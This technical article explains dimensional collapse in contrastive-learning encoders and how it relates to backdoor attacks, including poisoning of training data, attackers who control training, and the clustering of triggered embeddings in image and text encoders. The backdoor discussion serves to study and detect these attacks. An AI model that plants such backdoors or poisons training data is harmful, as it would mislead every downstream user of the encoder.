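# Dimensional collapse in contrastive learning embeddings and its security implications

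## What contrastive learning, dimensional collapse and backdoors are

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network, called an encoder, turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the encoder until related inputs have similar embeddings and unrelated inputs have different ones. Developers then use trained encoders, often downloaded from somebody else, for image search, classification and other tasks.

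Researchers who study training have found that these embeddings often vary in far fewer directions than their number of dimensions would allow, which they call dimensional collapse. Security researchers have found that once an attacker has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern, inputs with that pattern get nearly the same embedding. Vectors crowd together in both cases, and both literatures use the word "collapse". The two may be the same phenomenon in some attacks, but an encoder can show either without the other, and much of the confusion between them comes from loose terms.

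### How an encoder learns from comparisons

An encoder *f* takes an input *x* and returns an embedding *f(x)*, a vector of fixed length *d*. For ResNet-50, a common image network, *d* is 2,048. Unlabelled photographs have no labels to show which ones belong together, so the training procedure has to create related pairs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each photograph by randomly cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. These copies, called augmented views, form a positive pair, and views of the other photographs in the same batch serve as negatives. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has separate encoders for images and text, and each of its positive pairs is a picture and its caption.

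A negative can be related to the example it is contrasted with. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* that if a batch contains two different dogs, each counts as a negative for the other.

The usual training loss is InfoNCE, a name that dates from 2018, though Balestriero and colleagues trace contrastive losses back to 1993. For one input *i* it reads

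$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k^{-})/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector the network computes for one view of the input, $z_i^{+}$ is the vector for the other view, and $z_1^{-}, \dots, z_K^{-}$ are the vectors for *K* negatives. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is a positive number the trainer picks. The fraction is the share of total similarity that comes from $z_i^{+}$, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. Published variants differ slightly, mostly in which terms they keep in the denominator.

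Suppose the true partner has cosine 0.8 and each of three negatives has cosine 0.2. At τ = 1, the partner's share is 38% and the loss is 0.97. At τ = 0.1, the share is 99% and the loss is 0.007, because a low temperature magnifies differences. Now suppose the encoder gives every input the same vector. All the cosines are 1, the share is 25%, and the loss is log 4, about 1.39, at any temperature. Negatives rule out this solution by making its loss high. But the loss depends on the embeddings only through cosines between pairs, and embeddings that leave some directions of the space empty can still have a low loss.

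*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) uses the squared-distance term $-|z_i - z_i'|^2/2$ in the loss where the formula above has a cosine. For vectors of length one, the two versions agree at τ = 1, because this term equals the cosine minus one and the constant cancels from the fraction.

SimCLR adds a small network, the projector *g*, on top of the encoder *f* and applies this loss to the vectors *g(f(x))* rather than to the encoder's output. The projector is usually two or three layers deep. After training, developers discard it and keep *f*, whose output is much more useful than if it had been trained without a projector. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and then tested a simple classifier on the encoder's output.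 Its accuracy was 66.5% with a two-layer projector, 61.1% with a purely linear one and 51.5% with none.

Researchers haven't settled why the projector helps so much. It may help partly because matching views is a different task from the one the encoder will do later, so the last layers specialise in the wrong task and are best removed. Balestriero and colleagues also tested VICReg, a related method without negatives. They used a second network, trained with labels, to filter out pairs of views whose content did not match. Filtering raised accuracy from 50.1% to 56.4% without a projector, but only from 68.9% to 69.5% with one. This fits the idea that the projector reduces the damage from mismatched pairs.

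With a projector, each input has two vectors, and papers name them differently, which makes comparisons confusing. Jing and colleagues call the encoder's output the "representation" and the projector's output the "embedding", while most of the security literature calls the encoder's output the embedding. The two sets of vectors can have quite different shapes. Balestriero and colleagues illustrate cases in which the vectors have collapsed after the projector but not before it. The encoder's output, *f(x)*, is normally the vector that matters to a later user, and so to an attacker.

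To use the encoder, a developer freezes its weights, computes embeddings for some labelled examples and trains a linear classifier on them. Researchers call this a linear probe and also use it to test embedding quality. With CLIP, the user can skip this training and instead embed captions such as "a photo of a ship", then pick the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. The encoder doesn't change in either case, so a flaw in its embeddings carries over to everything built on it.

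### Four things that go by the name of collapse

In complete collapse, every input gets the same embedding. If photographs of a ship, a dog and a street all map to (0.6, 0.8), no classifier that uses only the embeddings can tell them apart.

Dimensional collapse is a milder form, in which the embeddings of ordinary inputs differ from one another but vary in fewer directions than the space offers. For example, the three-dimensional embeddings (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) are well separated, but their third coordinate is always 0. Jing and colleagues found dimensional collapse in SimCLR at the projector's output, where a number of the 128 directions had almost no variance. They attribute it partly to strong augmentation and partly to the way the layers of a network learn together.

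Anisotropy means that the embeddings favour some directions, often so strongly that they all sit in a narrow cone and even unrelated inputs have similar embeddings. For example, the six vectors (11, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0), (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) all point in nearly the same direction, and every pair has a cosine of at least 0.98. Around their mean, however, they spread equally along all three axes, so the set is extremely anisotropic but has no dimensional collapse. The four vectors in the previous example are the reverse case, with a missing dimension and no shared direction.

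Triggered-set concentration occurs when the embeddings of inputs carrying an attacker's trigger, the pattern that activates a backdoor, crowd into a small region, regardless of how the embeddings of ordinary inputs are distributed. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, ran 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, through a backdoored encoder. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images was 0.2442 when the images were clean and 0.9904 after the researchers stamped the trigger on them. The same trigger in a clean encoder produced an average of 0.2922, so the shared pixels cannot by themselves account for the crowding.

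Researchers use "collapse" for four different things. Jing and colleagues distinguish "complete collapse" from "dimensional collapse". In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) track "cosine collapse", a rise in average pairwise similarity, which is anisotropy. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) use "dimensional collapse" for the clustering of triggered embeddings around the attacker's target, though their argument concerns triggered inputs, not ordinary ones.

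The ambiguity can make compatible claims seem to conflict. Balestriero and colleagues write that the projector is not responsible for avoiding collapse, while Jing and colleagues call it essential for preventing dimensional collapse in the encoder's output. Both can be right if Balestriero and colleagues mean complete collapse, as they probably do.

### Counting the directions in use

The measurements start from the covariance matrix of *N* embeddings. Subtract the mean embedding from each of them and stack the results as the rows of a matrix *Z*, called the centred embedding matrix. The covariance matrix is then

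$$C = \frac{Z^{\top}Z}{N}$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along one of them. Dividing every eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_k$ that add up to one.

The hard rank of *C* is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It is a poor test for collapse because it counts a direction with a trillionth of the variance the same as any other. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the term "soft collapse" for embeddings that formally fill every dimension but effectively occupy only a few. It also warns that in methods without negatives, the training loss can be low even when the embeddings have collapsed in this way.

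Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a count that takes the sizes of the eigenvalues into account. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

$$\mathrm{erank}(C) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

with the natural logarithm, and with zero shares contributing nothing. They proved that the result always lies between 1 and the hard rank. It reaches the hard rank only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Their own illustration is a cloud of points with two highly correlated coordinates, where the hard rank is 2 and the effective rank barely exceeds 1. Del Giudice (2020) gives a plain reading of such measures, as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual, uneven set.

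The participation ratio serves the same purpose with a different formula:

$$\mathrm{PR}(C) = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

If *n* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio equals *n*. If one of those *n* eigenvalues shrinks slightly, the ratio falls to between *n* − 1 and *n*, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" lower bound on the rank.

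If the eigenvalue shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the hard rank is 4 because all four are positive. The large share contributes about 0.030 to the entropy and the three small ones together about 0.138, for a total of 0.168, whose exponential is 1.18. The squared shares add up to 0.9412, so the participation ratio is 1/0.9412, or 1.06. Both values are close to 1, so the set is in practice one-dimensional. With shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, all three measures equal 2.

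| Eigenvalue shares | Hard rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| one of 0.5 and 500 of 0.001 | 501 | 44.7 | 3.99 |

The last row shows that the two softer measures can differ widely. Half the variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread thinly over 500, so the entropy measure gives about 45 dimensions and the ratio of squares gives about 4. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike the outputs of language models are, notes that entropy is more sensitive to such a tail than a ratio of squares. Neither number is wrong, and two papers could report them for the same embeddings.

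Papers compute the effective rank in two ways. Dinh and Vo use covariance eigenvalues, as above. *IConE* (2026) uses the singular values of the centred embedding matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots reduces the differences between the values, so eigenvalue shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an effective rank of about 2.2 instead of 1.18. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version.

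Centring matters as much, because subtracting the mean removes any direction that all the embeddings share, so these counts cannot detect a narrow cone. The six anisotropic vectors from the earlier example have an effective rank of 3 when centred and about 1.05 when not. If they are first rescaled to length one, a common step before computing cosines, (11, 0, 0) and (9, 0, 0) become the same point and the centred effective rank falls to about 2. Dinh and Vo therefore report average cosine alongside effective rank, and treat a falling rank, rising cosines and a shrinking spread of cosines as joint signs of trouble.

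Effective rank can also fail to reveal that triggered embeddings are concentrated. Roy and Vetterli proved that multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged, so a tiny ball of triggered embeddings, spread evenly in every direction around the attacker's target, would still have a high effective rank. Detecting that crowding requires the total variance, the average cosine or the distance to the target. A small sample can cause the opposite error and make embeddings look collapsed when they are not, because *N* centred points span at most *N* − 1 directions. Fifty triggered images in a 512-dimensional space will seem to occupy at most 49 dimensions, with or without a backdoor.

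### Backdoors, and the people who plant them

A backdoored encoder behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, which may be a patch of pixels in an image or a particular word in a sentence. *DeDe* (2024) puts this in three equations. Write θ for the weights of a clean encoder, θ* for those of the backdoored one, and $x \oplus t$ for an input with the trigger applied. Then

$$f_{\theta^*}(x) = f_{\theta}(x), \qquad f_{\theta^*}(x \oplus t) = e^*, \qquad f_{\theta}(x \oplus t) = f_{\theta}(x)$$

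where $e^*$ is the embedding that the attacker wants. The backdoor acts only when a tampered encoder meets a triggered input.

Real encoders satisfy these equations approximately. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the average cosine between clean images rose slightly, from 0.2193 in the clean encoder to 0.2442 in the backdoored one. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) reports a similar pattern for the text encoders that guide image generators. After the researchers planted 32 backdoors in one encoder, the embeddings of 1,000 ordinary prompts stayed in much the same places, while those of prompts with a trigger overlapped with the attacker's target prompts. The evidence for this is a two-dimensional plot, and the paper cautions that such plots exaggerate the separation between triggered and clean prompts. The plot therefore better supports the claim about where triggered prompts end up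 than any claim about how isolated they are.

The standard measure of a backdoor attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wants. If the attacker's target label is "truck", an ASR of 95% means that the classifier labels 95 of every 100 triggered images as trucks. The ASR needs to be compared with a baseline, because a classifier that mislabels 8% of clean images as trucks will also mislabel some triggered images as trucks, even without a backdoor.

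An encoder's ASR also depends on the classifier later trained on its embeddings. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit one. A classifier for house-number digits built on that encoder had an ASR of 100%. For classifiers of everyday objects and traffic signs built on the same encoder, they could report no ASR because neither task has a class for the digit one. The triggered embeddings were unchanged, so concentration in the embedding space and harm in a finished product need to be measured separately. In their review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) similarly distinguish attackers who want one particular misclassification from attackers who want control of a region of the embedding space, which can affect many tasks.

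What an attacker can do to the geometry of the embeddings depends heavily on access. Adding data to the training set, which researchers call poisoning, requires the least access of any way to plant a backdoor. Encoders often learn from images and captions collected from the web with little review, so an attacker could plausibly add some files. In the setting that Chen and colleagues study, the attacker contributes at most 0.5% of the training data and knows neither the network's architecture nor the training method. Such an attacker can only plant the backdoor through the ordinary contrastive loss, for example by making the trigger and the target appear in views of the same image.

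An attacker who controls training has far more freedom. This could be a company that publishes a doctored encoder, or a person who retrains a clean one and uploads the result. Such an attacker can add a term to the loss that directly pulls triggered inputs towards the target. Chen and colleagues treat these attacks as an upper limit on what poisoning could achieve. Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared encoder without pooling their data, falls in between, because a malicious participant shapes only some of the updates.

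Other attackers have access only to the finished model. They can study its embeddings and craft inputs accordingly, but they cannot change its weights, so they did not cause any collapse or anisotropy they find. They may still exploit it. For instance, if all embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the embedding of a single crafted input starts out close to many others.

### How collapse and attack could be related

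Given a crowded set of embeddings and a working attack, four explanations are possible.

Collapse may arise in ordinary training and play no part in the attack. In that case, the encoder would neglect the same directions even without an attacker, and the attack would work equally well on an encoder that used every direction.

Collapse may arise in ordinary training, and an attacker may then exploit it even without access to the training process. Such an attack depends on the collapse, so it would be harder against an encoder whose embeddings are spread over more dimensions.

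The concentration of triggered images' embeddings may be a by-product of the attack. A poisoner who wants a classifier to label these images "truck" only needs their embeddings to fall somewhere on the "truck" side of its boundary. If the embeddings still cluster tightly, that comes from how contrastive training handles the poisoned pairs, and the attack might have succeeded without it.

The attacker's objective may also require triggered embeddings to be concentrated. A loss term that pushes every triggered input towards one target embedding is at its minimum only when all the triggered embeddings point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues build their poisoning attack around an approximation of such a term.

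More than one of these can be true of the same encoder. Its embeddings of ordinary inputs may have lost dimensions for unrelated reasons, while a loss term pushes the embeddings of triggered inputs together. The triggered embeddings alone can't show whether the loss explicitly required them to cluster or the clustering was a by-product, even if their average cosine similarity is 0.99.

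## Mathematical explanations of collapse in ordinary training

Jing and colleagues note that one might expect negatives to prevent dimensional collapse as well as complete collapse, since they push embeddings apart. *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* (2024) shows that InfoNCE is lowest within a batch when the two views of each input coincide and the different inputs lie at the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. A simplex with 129 corners needs all 128 dimensions that Jing and colleagues gave their embeddings. If a trained encoder leaves some of those dimensions nearly empty, something must have kept it from this ideal solution. Possible causes are the augmentation, the network's layers and the size of the training steps.

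### Augmentation that varies more than the data

To study augmentation, Jing and colleagues use the simplest possible encoder, a single weight matrix *W* that turns an input *x* into $z = Wx$. Augmentation adds random noise to *x*. The loss is InfoNCE with squared distances, and nothing rescales the embeddings to length one. They treat training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so *W* changes smoothly over time *t*:

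$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^{\top}, \qquad \hat\Sigma_1 = \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^{\top}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are two views of input *i*. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of input *i*'s total similarity that comes from input *j*, and $\alpha_{ii}$ is the share from its own second view. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how much inputs differ from each other, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ measures how much two views of the same input differ. *X* is therefore roughly the covariance of the data minus the covariance of the augmentation.

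If *X* stays constant, the equation has the exact solution $W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$. Along an eigenvector of *X* with eigenvalue λ, training multiplies the encoder's response by $e^{\lambda t}$, so the response grows if λ is positive and shrinks towards zero if λ is negative. The embedding covariance is $W\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,W^{\top}$, so input variation along a direction that *W* maps to zero does not appear in the embeddings.

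Suppose, using invented numbers, that photographs differ only in shape, with variance 2, and brightness, with variance 1, and that augmentation changes shape with variance 1 and brightness with variance 2. Then *X* has the entries 2 − 1 = 1 for shape and 1 − 2 = −1 for brightness. If both weights start at 1, then at *t* = 3 the weight on shape is $e^3$, about 20, and the weight on brightness is $e^{-3}$, about 0.05, so the embedding is effectively one-dimensional. Brightness is a poor cue for matching copies of a photograph because it varies more between those copies than between different photographs.

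Jing and colleagues checked the prediction on a 16 × 16 weight matrix, *W*. The data varied equally in all 16 directions, and the noise affected only eight of them. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of *W* (the factors by which it stretches its main directions) fell to nearly zero.

However, the proof holds *X* fixed, and in real training *X* changes because the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the embeddings. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, argue that this changes the conclusion. When they expand the loss for small *W*, the attraction between views adds a term that shrinks *W* along the augmentation noise. The same noise also scatters the negatives, so the repulsion adds an equal and opposite term. The two cancel, leaving only the covariance of the clean data, which has no negative eigenvalues.

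The same cancellation occurs in the formula for *X* if both views are augmented, as in SimCLR, because the differences $x_i - x_j$ then also contain augmentation noise. For small *W*, all the shares are nearly equal. In the illustration, the inputs that reach the encoder have variance 2 + 1 = 3 in shape and 1 + 2 = 3 in brightness. Subtracting the augmentation variance leaves 2 and 1, both positive, so both weights grow.

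Ziyin and colleagues conclude that there is no collapse in the setting Jing and colleagues studied. For a linear encoder with Gaussian data and noise, they prove that every local minimum of their approximate loss uses as many dimensions as the data and the encoder allow. Solutions that use fewer dimensions are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. This is hard to reconcile with the 16 × 16 simulation. Gradient descent is slow near a saddle, so the simulation may have stopped before the tiny singular values had time to grow.

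Their analysis does find collapse for versions of the loss that leave the positive pair out of the denominator. A direction with data variance $a_i$ and augmentation variance $c_i$ then collapses if $c_i/N \geq a_i$, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, the augmentation variance would have to be at least 1,000 times the data variance, so this hardly matters in practice. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is a more plausible cause. With strength γ, it changes the condition to $c_i/N + \gamma \geq a_i$, so any direction with data variance below γ collapses even without augmentation.

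With normalisation, collapse again depends on the balance between data and augmentation in each direction, but now relative to the other directions. Ziyin and colleagues model normalisation by requiring the embeddings to have an average squared length of 1. For InfoNCE, a direction's survival then depends on the share of its variance that comes from the data, $a_i/(a_i + c_i)$. It survives only if this share is less than 2/*d* below the average, where *d* is the number of surviving directions. If nine directions have a share of 0.9 and a tenth has 0.3, the average is 0.84. The tenth would need a share above 0.64 to survive, so it collapses.

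Strong augmentation can therefore make an encoder lose dimensions, though probably not by the mechanism that Jing and colleagues first described. The corrected account is also limited, because it assumes a linear encoder and noise that varies along the same axes as the data, and it uses an expansion that is accurate only for small weights. Jing and colleagues expected the meaning of "strong" to be more complicated in a nonlinear network and to depend on what the network can compute.

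### Why extra layers favour a few directions

Their other explanation applies even when augmentation is weak. In that case *X* has only positive eigenvalues, and a single weight matrix should keep every direction. Jing and colleagues add a second matrix, so that $z = W_2W_1x$, and keep the other assumptions. The equations become

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}W_2W_1X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2W_1XW_1^{\top}$$

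Each layer's growth now depends on the other layer. These equations imply that the difference $W_1W_1^{\top} - W_2^{\top}W_2$ never changes, while both matrices keep growing. If they grow large enough, the fixed difference becomes negligible and the two products are nearly equal. The second layer then responds most to the direction in which the first layer's output is strongest, second most to the second strongest direction, and so on. Jing and colleagues call this alignment.

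The proof assumes that each layer's singular values are distinct and that the weights grow without limit. It shows only that the weights keep growing, so they could still approach a finite limit. In a two-layer simulation, however, the layers aligned as predicted.

Once the layers have aligned, the *k*-th singular values of the two matrices follow

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,q, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,q$$

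where *q* is the positive strength of *X* along that direction. Small singular values grow slowly because the growth rate is a product of three small numbers. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are equal, their product *s*, the encoder's total response, grows at the rate $2qs^2$. With one layer the rate would be only $qs$.

If *q* = 1 and the responses in two directions start at 0.2 and 0.1, both grow by the same factor in a one-layer encoder, so the first stays twice the second. In a two-layer encoder, they reach 1.0 and 0.17 at *t* = 2, a ratio of 6. By *t* = 2.4 they are 5.0 and 0.19, a ratio of 26. At that point, if the inputs vary equally in both directions, the embeddings have almost 700 times as much variance along the first direction as along the second.

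The weak direction has grown in this example, but far less than the strong one, so the hard rank is still 2 while the effective rank is close to 1. The example also breaks down at *t* = 2.5, when the stronger response becomes infinite because *X* is held fixed. In real training, the gradient weakens as the embeddings separate, and how far the weak directions catch up depends on details the equations leave out.

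Jing and colleagues found more collapsed dimensions when they added layers to their small networks, and a similar pattern when they put a standard nonlinearity between the layers. This explanation is therefore somewhat better supported than the one based on augmentation. However, the small networks differ greatly from the ImageNet encoder the researchers set out to explain, which had normalised embeddings and a nominal learning rate of 4.8. The researchers also acknowledge that the theory cannot fully explain why a nonlinear projector protects the encoder's output.

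In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2021 account as limited to toy examples and examine which layer loses the dimensions. They treat the last layers as linear and prove that if the features entering a layer vary in every direction, only that layer's weights can remove a direction from the output. This nearly restates the problem, since it doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

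Their analysis of directions with little variance, rather than none, is more informative and finds several possible causes. The last layer's weights may be small in that direction. The last layer may also draw on directions that the layer before it barely produces, or the two layers together may draw on directions in which the earlier features hardly vary. For example, weights of 1 and 0.01 applied to two features that both have variance 1 give embeddings with variances 1 and 0.0001. Weights of 1 and 1 applied to features with variances 1 and 0.0001 give the same result, so the eigenvalues of the embeddings alone are not enough to identify the cause. In trained image encoders, Manna and colleagues found the collapse mainly in whichever layer feeds the contrastive loss, which is the encoder's last layer when there is no projector.

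### Steps that are too large

Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, blame the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They start from a property of losses that depend only on cosines. Write $h_i$ for an embedding before rescaling and $z_i = h_i/\lVert h_i\rVert$ for the version with length one. The gradient with respect to $h_i$ is

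$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\left(I - z_iz_i^{\top}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

The bracket removes any part of the gradient that points along $z_i$, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity to other vectors. If every embedding lies on the same line through the origin, all the attractions and repulsions lie on that line too, so the bracket removes them and the gradient is zero. A fully collapsed set of embeddings is therefore a stationary point of the loss.

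The earlier version of the paper, *Preventing Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes (CLOP)* (2024), called these points "local minima". The 2025 lemma calls them stationary points, and its proof shows only that the gradient is zero there. When all the embeddings are identical, a short calculation shows that the point is not a minimum. In the earlier example with three negatives, the loss was 1.39. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss falls to 1.31 if the two views of each input stay together while different inputs move apart until their cosines are 0.99. An exactly collapsed encoder would stay collapsed, but a small disturbance could let training move it out of collapse.

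Li and colleagues simulated 50 random embeddings in 50 dimensions, with the two views of each input already merged and a temperature of 0.1. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, repulsion spread the embeddings out, but at a learning rate of 1 their mean shifted sharply and they collapsed onto a line.

Li and colleagues attribute this to overshooting. Repulsion normally pushes embeddings away from their common mean, which moves the mean towards zero. From the update they start with, one step turns the mean into

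$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(1 - \frac{2\eta}{\tau}\beta_i\right)h_i$$

where η is the learning rate and $\beta_i$ depends on the lengths of the embeddings and how similar they are. Suppose $\beta_i$ is 0.2 for every embedding. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, one step multiplies the mean by 0.96 and 0.6. At a learning rate of 1 it multiplies the mean by −3, so the mean passes zero and ends up three times as long on the other side. The embeddings now share a large component and point in similar directions. They may also be slow to recover, because the gradient is divided by the length of $h_i$ and the vectors have become longer.

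The paper also derives a range of safe learning rates centred on τ/2 and claims that training inevitably collapses outside it. The derivation is wrong because the appendix replaces $1 - (2\eta/\tau)\beta_i$ with $(1 - 2\eta/\tau)\beta_i$, which is a different quantity. At a learning rate of zero the embeddings don't move, yet for embeddings of length 2 the resulting formula shrinks their mean to less than half its length. Even a correct upper limit on the mean's growth could not prove that the mean grows. The simulation doesn't depend on this formula. It shows that overshooting can cause collapse, but because it moves free points without a network, it doesn't show at what learning rate a real encoder would collapse.

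Overshooting and the 2021 explanations can both be true because they rest on largely different assumptions. Jing and colleagues assume infinitely small steps, which cannot overshoot. The simulation has no layers to align, and it has no augmentation noise because the views have already merged. Overshooting drives all embeddings towards one line, and a lower learning rate should prevent it, whereas alignment between layers leaves several directions with very unequal variance and would persist however small the steps.

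### Graph encoders

Some encoders take graphs as input, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as the connections between them. A graph convolution layer mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. A pooling layer then combines the results, often by averaging, into one embedding for the whole graph. *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that both kinds of layer contribute to collapse.

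Pooling makes two views of a graph look alike before any training. In one of their examples, five nodes form a ring, and augmentation removes node 4 from one view and node 5 from the other. After one convolution and averaging, the embeddings are proportional to $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_5)W$ and $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)W$. Three of the four terms are the same, whatever the weights. For ring graphs and a random one-layer encoder without a nonlinearity, Sun and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected cosine between views:

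$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sim}] > \frac{n+2}{(\sqrt{n}+1)^2}$$

where *n* is the ratio of shared to unshared nodes. Removing 20% of the nodes gives *n* = 4 on average and a bound of 0.67. The formula cannot be right for very heavy removal, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible cosine, when *n* is below 1/4. That corresponds to removing more than 80% of the nodes, far beyond the 10% to 30% that worked best on most of their datasets.

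Similar views don't by themselves mean lost dimensions. Sun and colleagues add that each coordinate of one view's embedding is pulled in proportion to the same coordinate of the other view's embedding. Coordinates that start out large in both views therefore get the strongest pull, and a few of them come to dominate. They offer this step as an intuition and don't prove it. Their evidence that the same coordinates are large in both views is a picture of one graph's embeddings from an untrained encoder.

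For convolution, they consider *K* layers without nonlinearities or pooling. The growth rate of a singular value σ of the combined weights then contains the factor $K(\sigma^2)^{(K-1)/K}$. With three layers, this factor is about 22 times as large for σ = 1 as for σ = 0.1, so large singular values grow faster than small ones. This is essentially the 2021 argument about layers, applied to the weights of a graph encoder. Graphs add repeated mixing of neighbours, which makes the embeddings smoother.

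Neither proof covers a complete graph encoder, since the proof about pooling assumes a single layer and the proof about depth leaves out pooling. Node classification uses no pooling layer, so Sun and colleagues expect only the weights to cause collapse there. Their remedy was less impressive on those tasks, but that is only weak evidence for the explanation.

### Orthogonal classes by design

Developers sometimes want embeddings to concentrate. Late in training with labels, a classifier can undergo neural collapse, which *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) describes as the features of each class gathering at their mean while the class means spread out at equal angles. *Bridging Mini-Batch and Asymptotic Analysis in Contrastive Learning* reports that the supervised contrastive loss, which treats inputs with the same label as positives,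 is lowest when each class occupies one corner of a simplex. With ten classes, an encoder that reached this minimum would produce embeddings that span only nine dimensions, even if it had 2,048 available.

Li and colleagues aim for right angles between classes as a remedy for collapse. Their method, CLOP, gives each class a prototype, a fixed vector of length one at right angles to all the others. It then adds a term to the loss that pulls labelled embeddings towards the prototype of their class:

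$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLOP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(z_i, c_{y_i})\big)$$

Here *S* is the set of labelled examples, $c_{y_i}$ is the prototype for example *i*'s class, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Classes at right angles cannot all lie on one line, so the extra term counteracts the collapse seen in the simulation. The method needs some labels, and it assumes a fixed number of well-separated classes. The extra term affects unlabelled embeddings only indirectly, through their similarity to labelled ones.

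In ten runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CLOP averaged 78.0% accuracy with orthogonal prototypes and 76.8% with non-orthogonal ones. The gain is modest, but orthogonality did not hurt accuracy in this test. If CLOP's extra loss term were perfectly satisfied, every class would shrink to a single direction, and the labelled embeddings would use only 100 directions even if the encoder had more dimensions available. A tight cluster orthogonal to everything else may therefore be an ordinary class in an encoder that nobody has attacked.

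## Training experiments without an attacker

The derivations above describe linear encoders and freely moving points, so they don't predict how much collapse will occur in a real network. Several groups have measured collapse in networks that nobody attacked. Their results give a baseline for judging claims about attacks, but none of the groups tested whether a collapsed encoder is easier to attack.

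### The 2021 SimCLR run

In 2021, Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with a two-layer projector on ImageNet for 100 epochs and found that the projector's output had almost no variance in some directions. In this run, now the usual reference point, they passed the validation photographs through the network, computed the covariance matrix of the 128-dimensional outputs and plotted its singular values, which equal its eigenvalues, on a logarithmic scale. They don't state how many were practically zero or give an effective rank, so the run doesn't show how many of the 128 directions carried most of the variance.

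They also found that the encoder's 2,048-dimensional output collapsed when they trained without a projector but not when they trained with one.

Their theory of aligned layers suggested a simpler way to get the same protection. If the encoder's last layer can always rotate its output to suit a linear projector, the projector's own rotation is redundant, and only how much it stretches or blocks each direction matters. A fixed matrix that passes some coordinates and blocks the rest should therefore work about as well. They built DirectCLR on this idea. It has no projector and computes the InfoNCE loss on only the first $d_0$ coordinates of the encoder's output.

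| Between the encoder and the loss | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Two-layer nonlinear projector | 66.5% |
| First $d_0$ coordinates only (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3% |
| Trainable matrix | 61.1% |
| Trainable diagonal matrix | 60.2% |
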